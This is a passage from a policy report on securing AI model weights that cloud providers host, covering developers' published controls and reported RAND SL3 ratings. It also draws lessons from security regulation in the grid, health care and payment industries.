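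Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes the protections in more detail. It lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by a second employee and hourly renewal of privileged logins. It also says that Claude Opus 4.6, which required ASL-3 protection, was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as from Anthropic.

Some of those controls do not transfer easily to a host. One allows only Anthropic-managed devices to log in to systems containing weights. In Bedrock's deployment accounts, AWS's engineers would presumably use AWS's devices, so the host needs an equivalent rule. For each hosting arrangement, an assessor can go through the developer's published list and ask which company operates each control.

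The required protection also varies by model. In February, Anthropic did not require ASL-3 protection for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model on the same clouds. A host that stores both kinds of model could apply the stricter rules to all of Anthropic's models, or separate them and risk putting a file in the wrong place.

### Published ratings of developers

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. Some headlines and summaries said both companies were below SL3, which the original claim does not support.

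Free Press Journal quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". In the same article, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the developers could do much more and should be required to.

Anthropic's own account is consistent with part of this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's report by the security blog rud.is, says that Anthropic's weight protections still target criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not yet cover sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks, and Anthropic says that no leading developer can yet stop them. RAND's third level covers insiders with real access, so a company that excludes those insiders would struggle to meet the level in full.

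The August report also says that hosting makes the problem harder because Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is at different stages of development. Anthropic expects attackers to gain from better AI models faster than defenders do. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive as the company blocks easier ways of copying a model's abilities, such as training another model on its answers. The report lists ten controls, but Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of them, and rud.is notes that readers cannot tell which six. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much the controls achieve.

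Anthropic responded to the ratings by saying that stopping advanced state attackers needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter requiring cooperation with government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to Protothema. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* adds that Anthropic pointed to a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model and dozens of employees it had moved to security work. The article reports no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

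Anthropic had announced that delay a few days earlier. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The number of fixes shows effort, but it is little evidence of safety unless we also know how serious the flaws were and how many remain. The clusters do not protect copies of the models held by other cloud providers.

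The reported ratings are for developers, not for AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. A developer's rating may reflect its own offices, staff and research systems but leave out the host's technicians and buildings. The FedRAMP marketplace and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry list hosts, but a listing records compliance with general controls, not resistance to RAND's classes of attacker. A developer should not substitute one kind of result for the other.

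### Lessons from other high-risk industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, compared American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and concluded that a regime needs an overseer with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or rewards. Companies complied less where one of these was weak.

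The electric grid is the closest parallel to a model with several hosts. Utilities share power, so one that neglects security can endanger the whole grid, much as one weak host can expose a model that every other host protects well. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the United States, the industry set up voluntary standards, but some companies did not fully follow them. Congress did not give the industry's standards body the power to penalise violators until 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. Voluntary commitments like those in the White House accord could have the same weakness.

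Mitch and colleagues set out four approaches for AI and judged the likely effects of each:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for companies that sell AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
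| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The strictest approach would cover every developer of high-risk models and could include protection against state attackers. Its costs might slow innovation, shut out smaller companies and help foreign competitors that face looser rules. The second approach would extend FedRAMP to AI developers, but a company could avoid it by not selling to the government. The ratings are the researchers' judgements. The researchers found too little public data on security performance to say which existing regimes protect companies best, and they interviewed few current employees of AI developers.

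All four approaches target developers. For hosted weights, each would also need to state what the host must do and who may inspect it. Otherwise the developer would have a legal duty it could fulfil only through the host, and a small developer might lack the bargaining power to get the terms it needs.

The older regimes also show how checking can fail after the rules are in place. In health care, the number of federal investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and was 60 at one point, while reported incidents and complaints rose. Some scanning tools used to check payment companies missed known flaws, so companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses. FedRAMP's delays led some agencies to use cloud services that it had not authorised. The security programme for chemical plants went more than ten years without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance, and its legal authority expired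 in 2023.

Illinois's audits could face the same problems from 2028. An auditor of hosted weights has to understand AI systems, cloud infrastructure and physical security, and needs permission to enter another company's buildings. If few firms can do that work, auditors may examine the developer's documents and accept the host's existing certificates for the rest.
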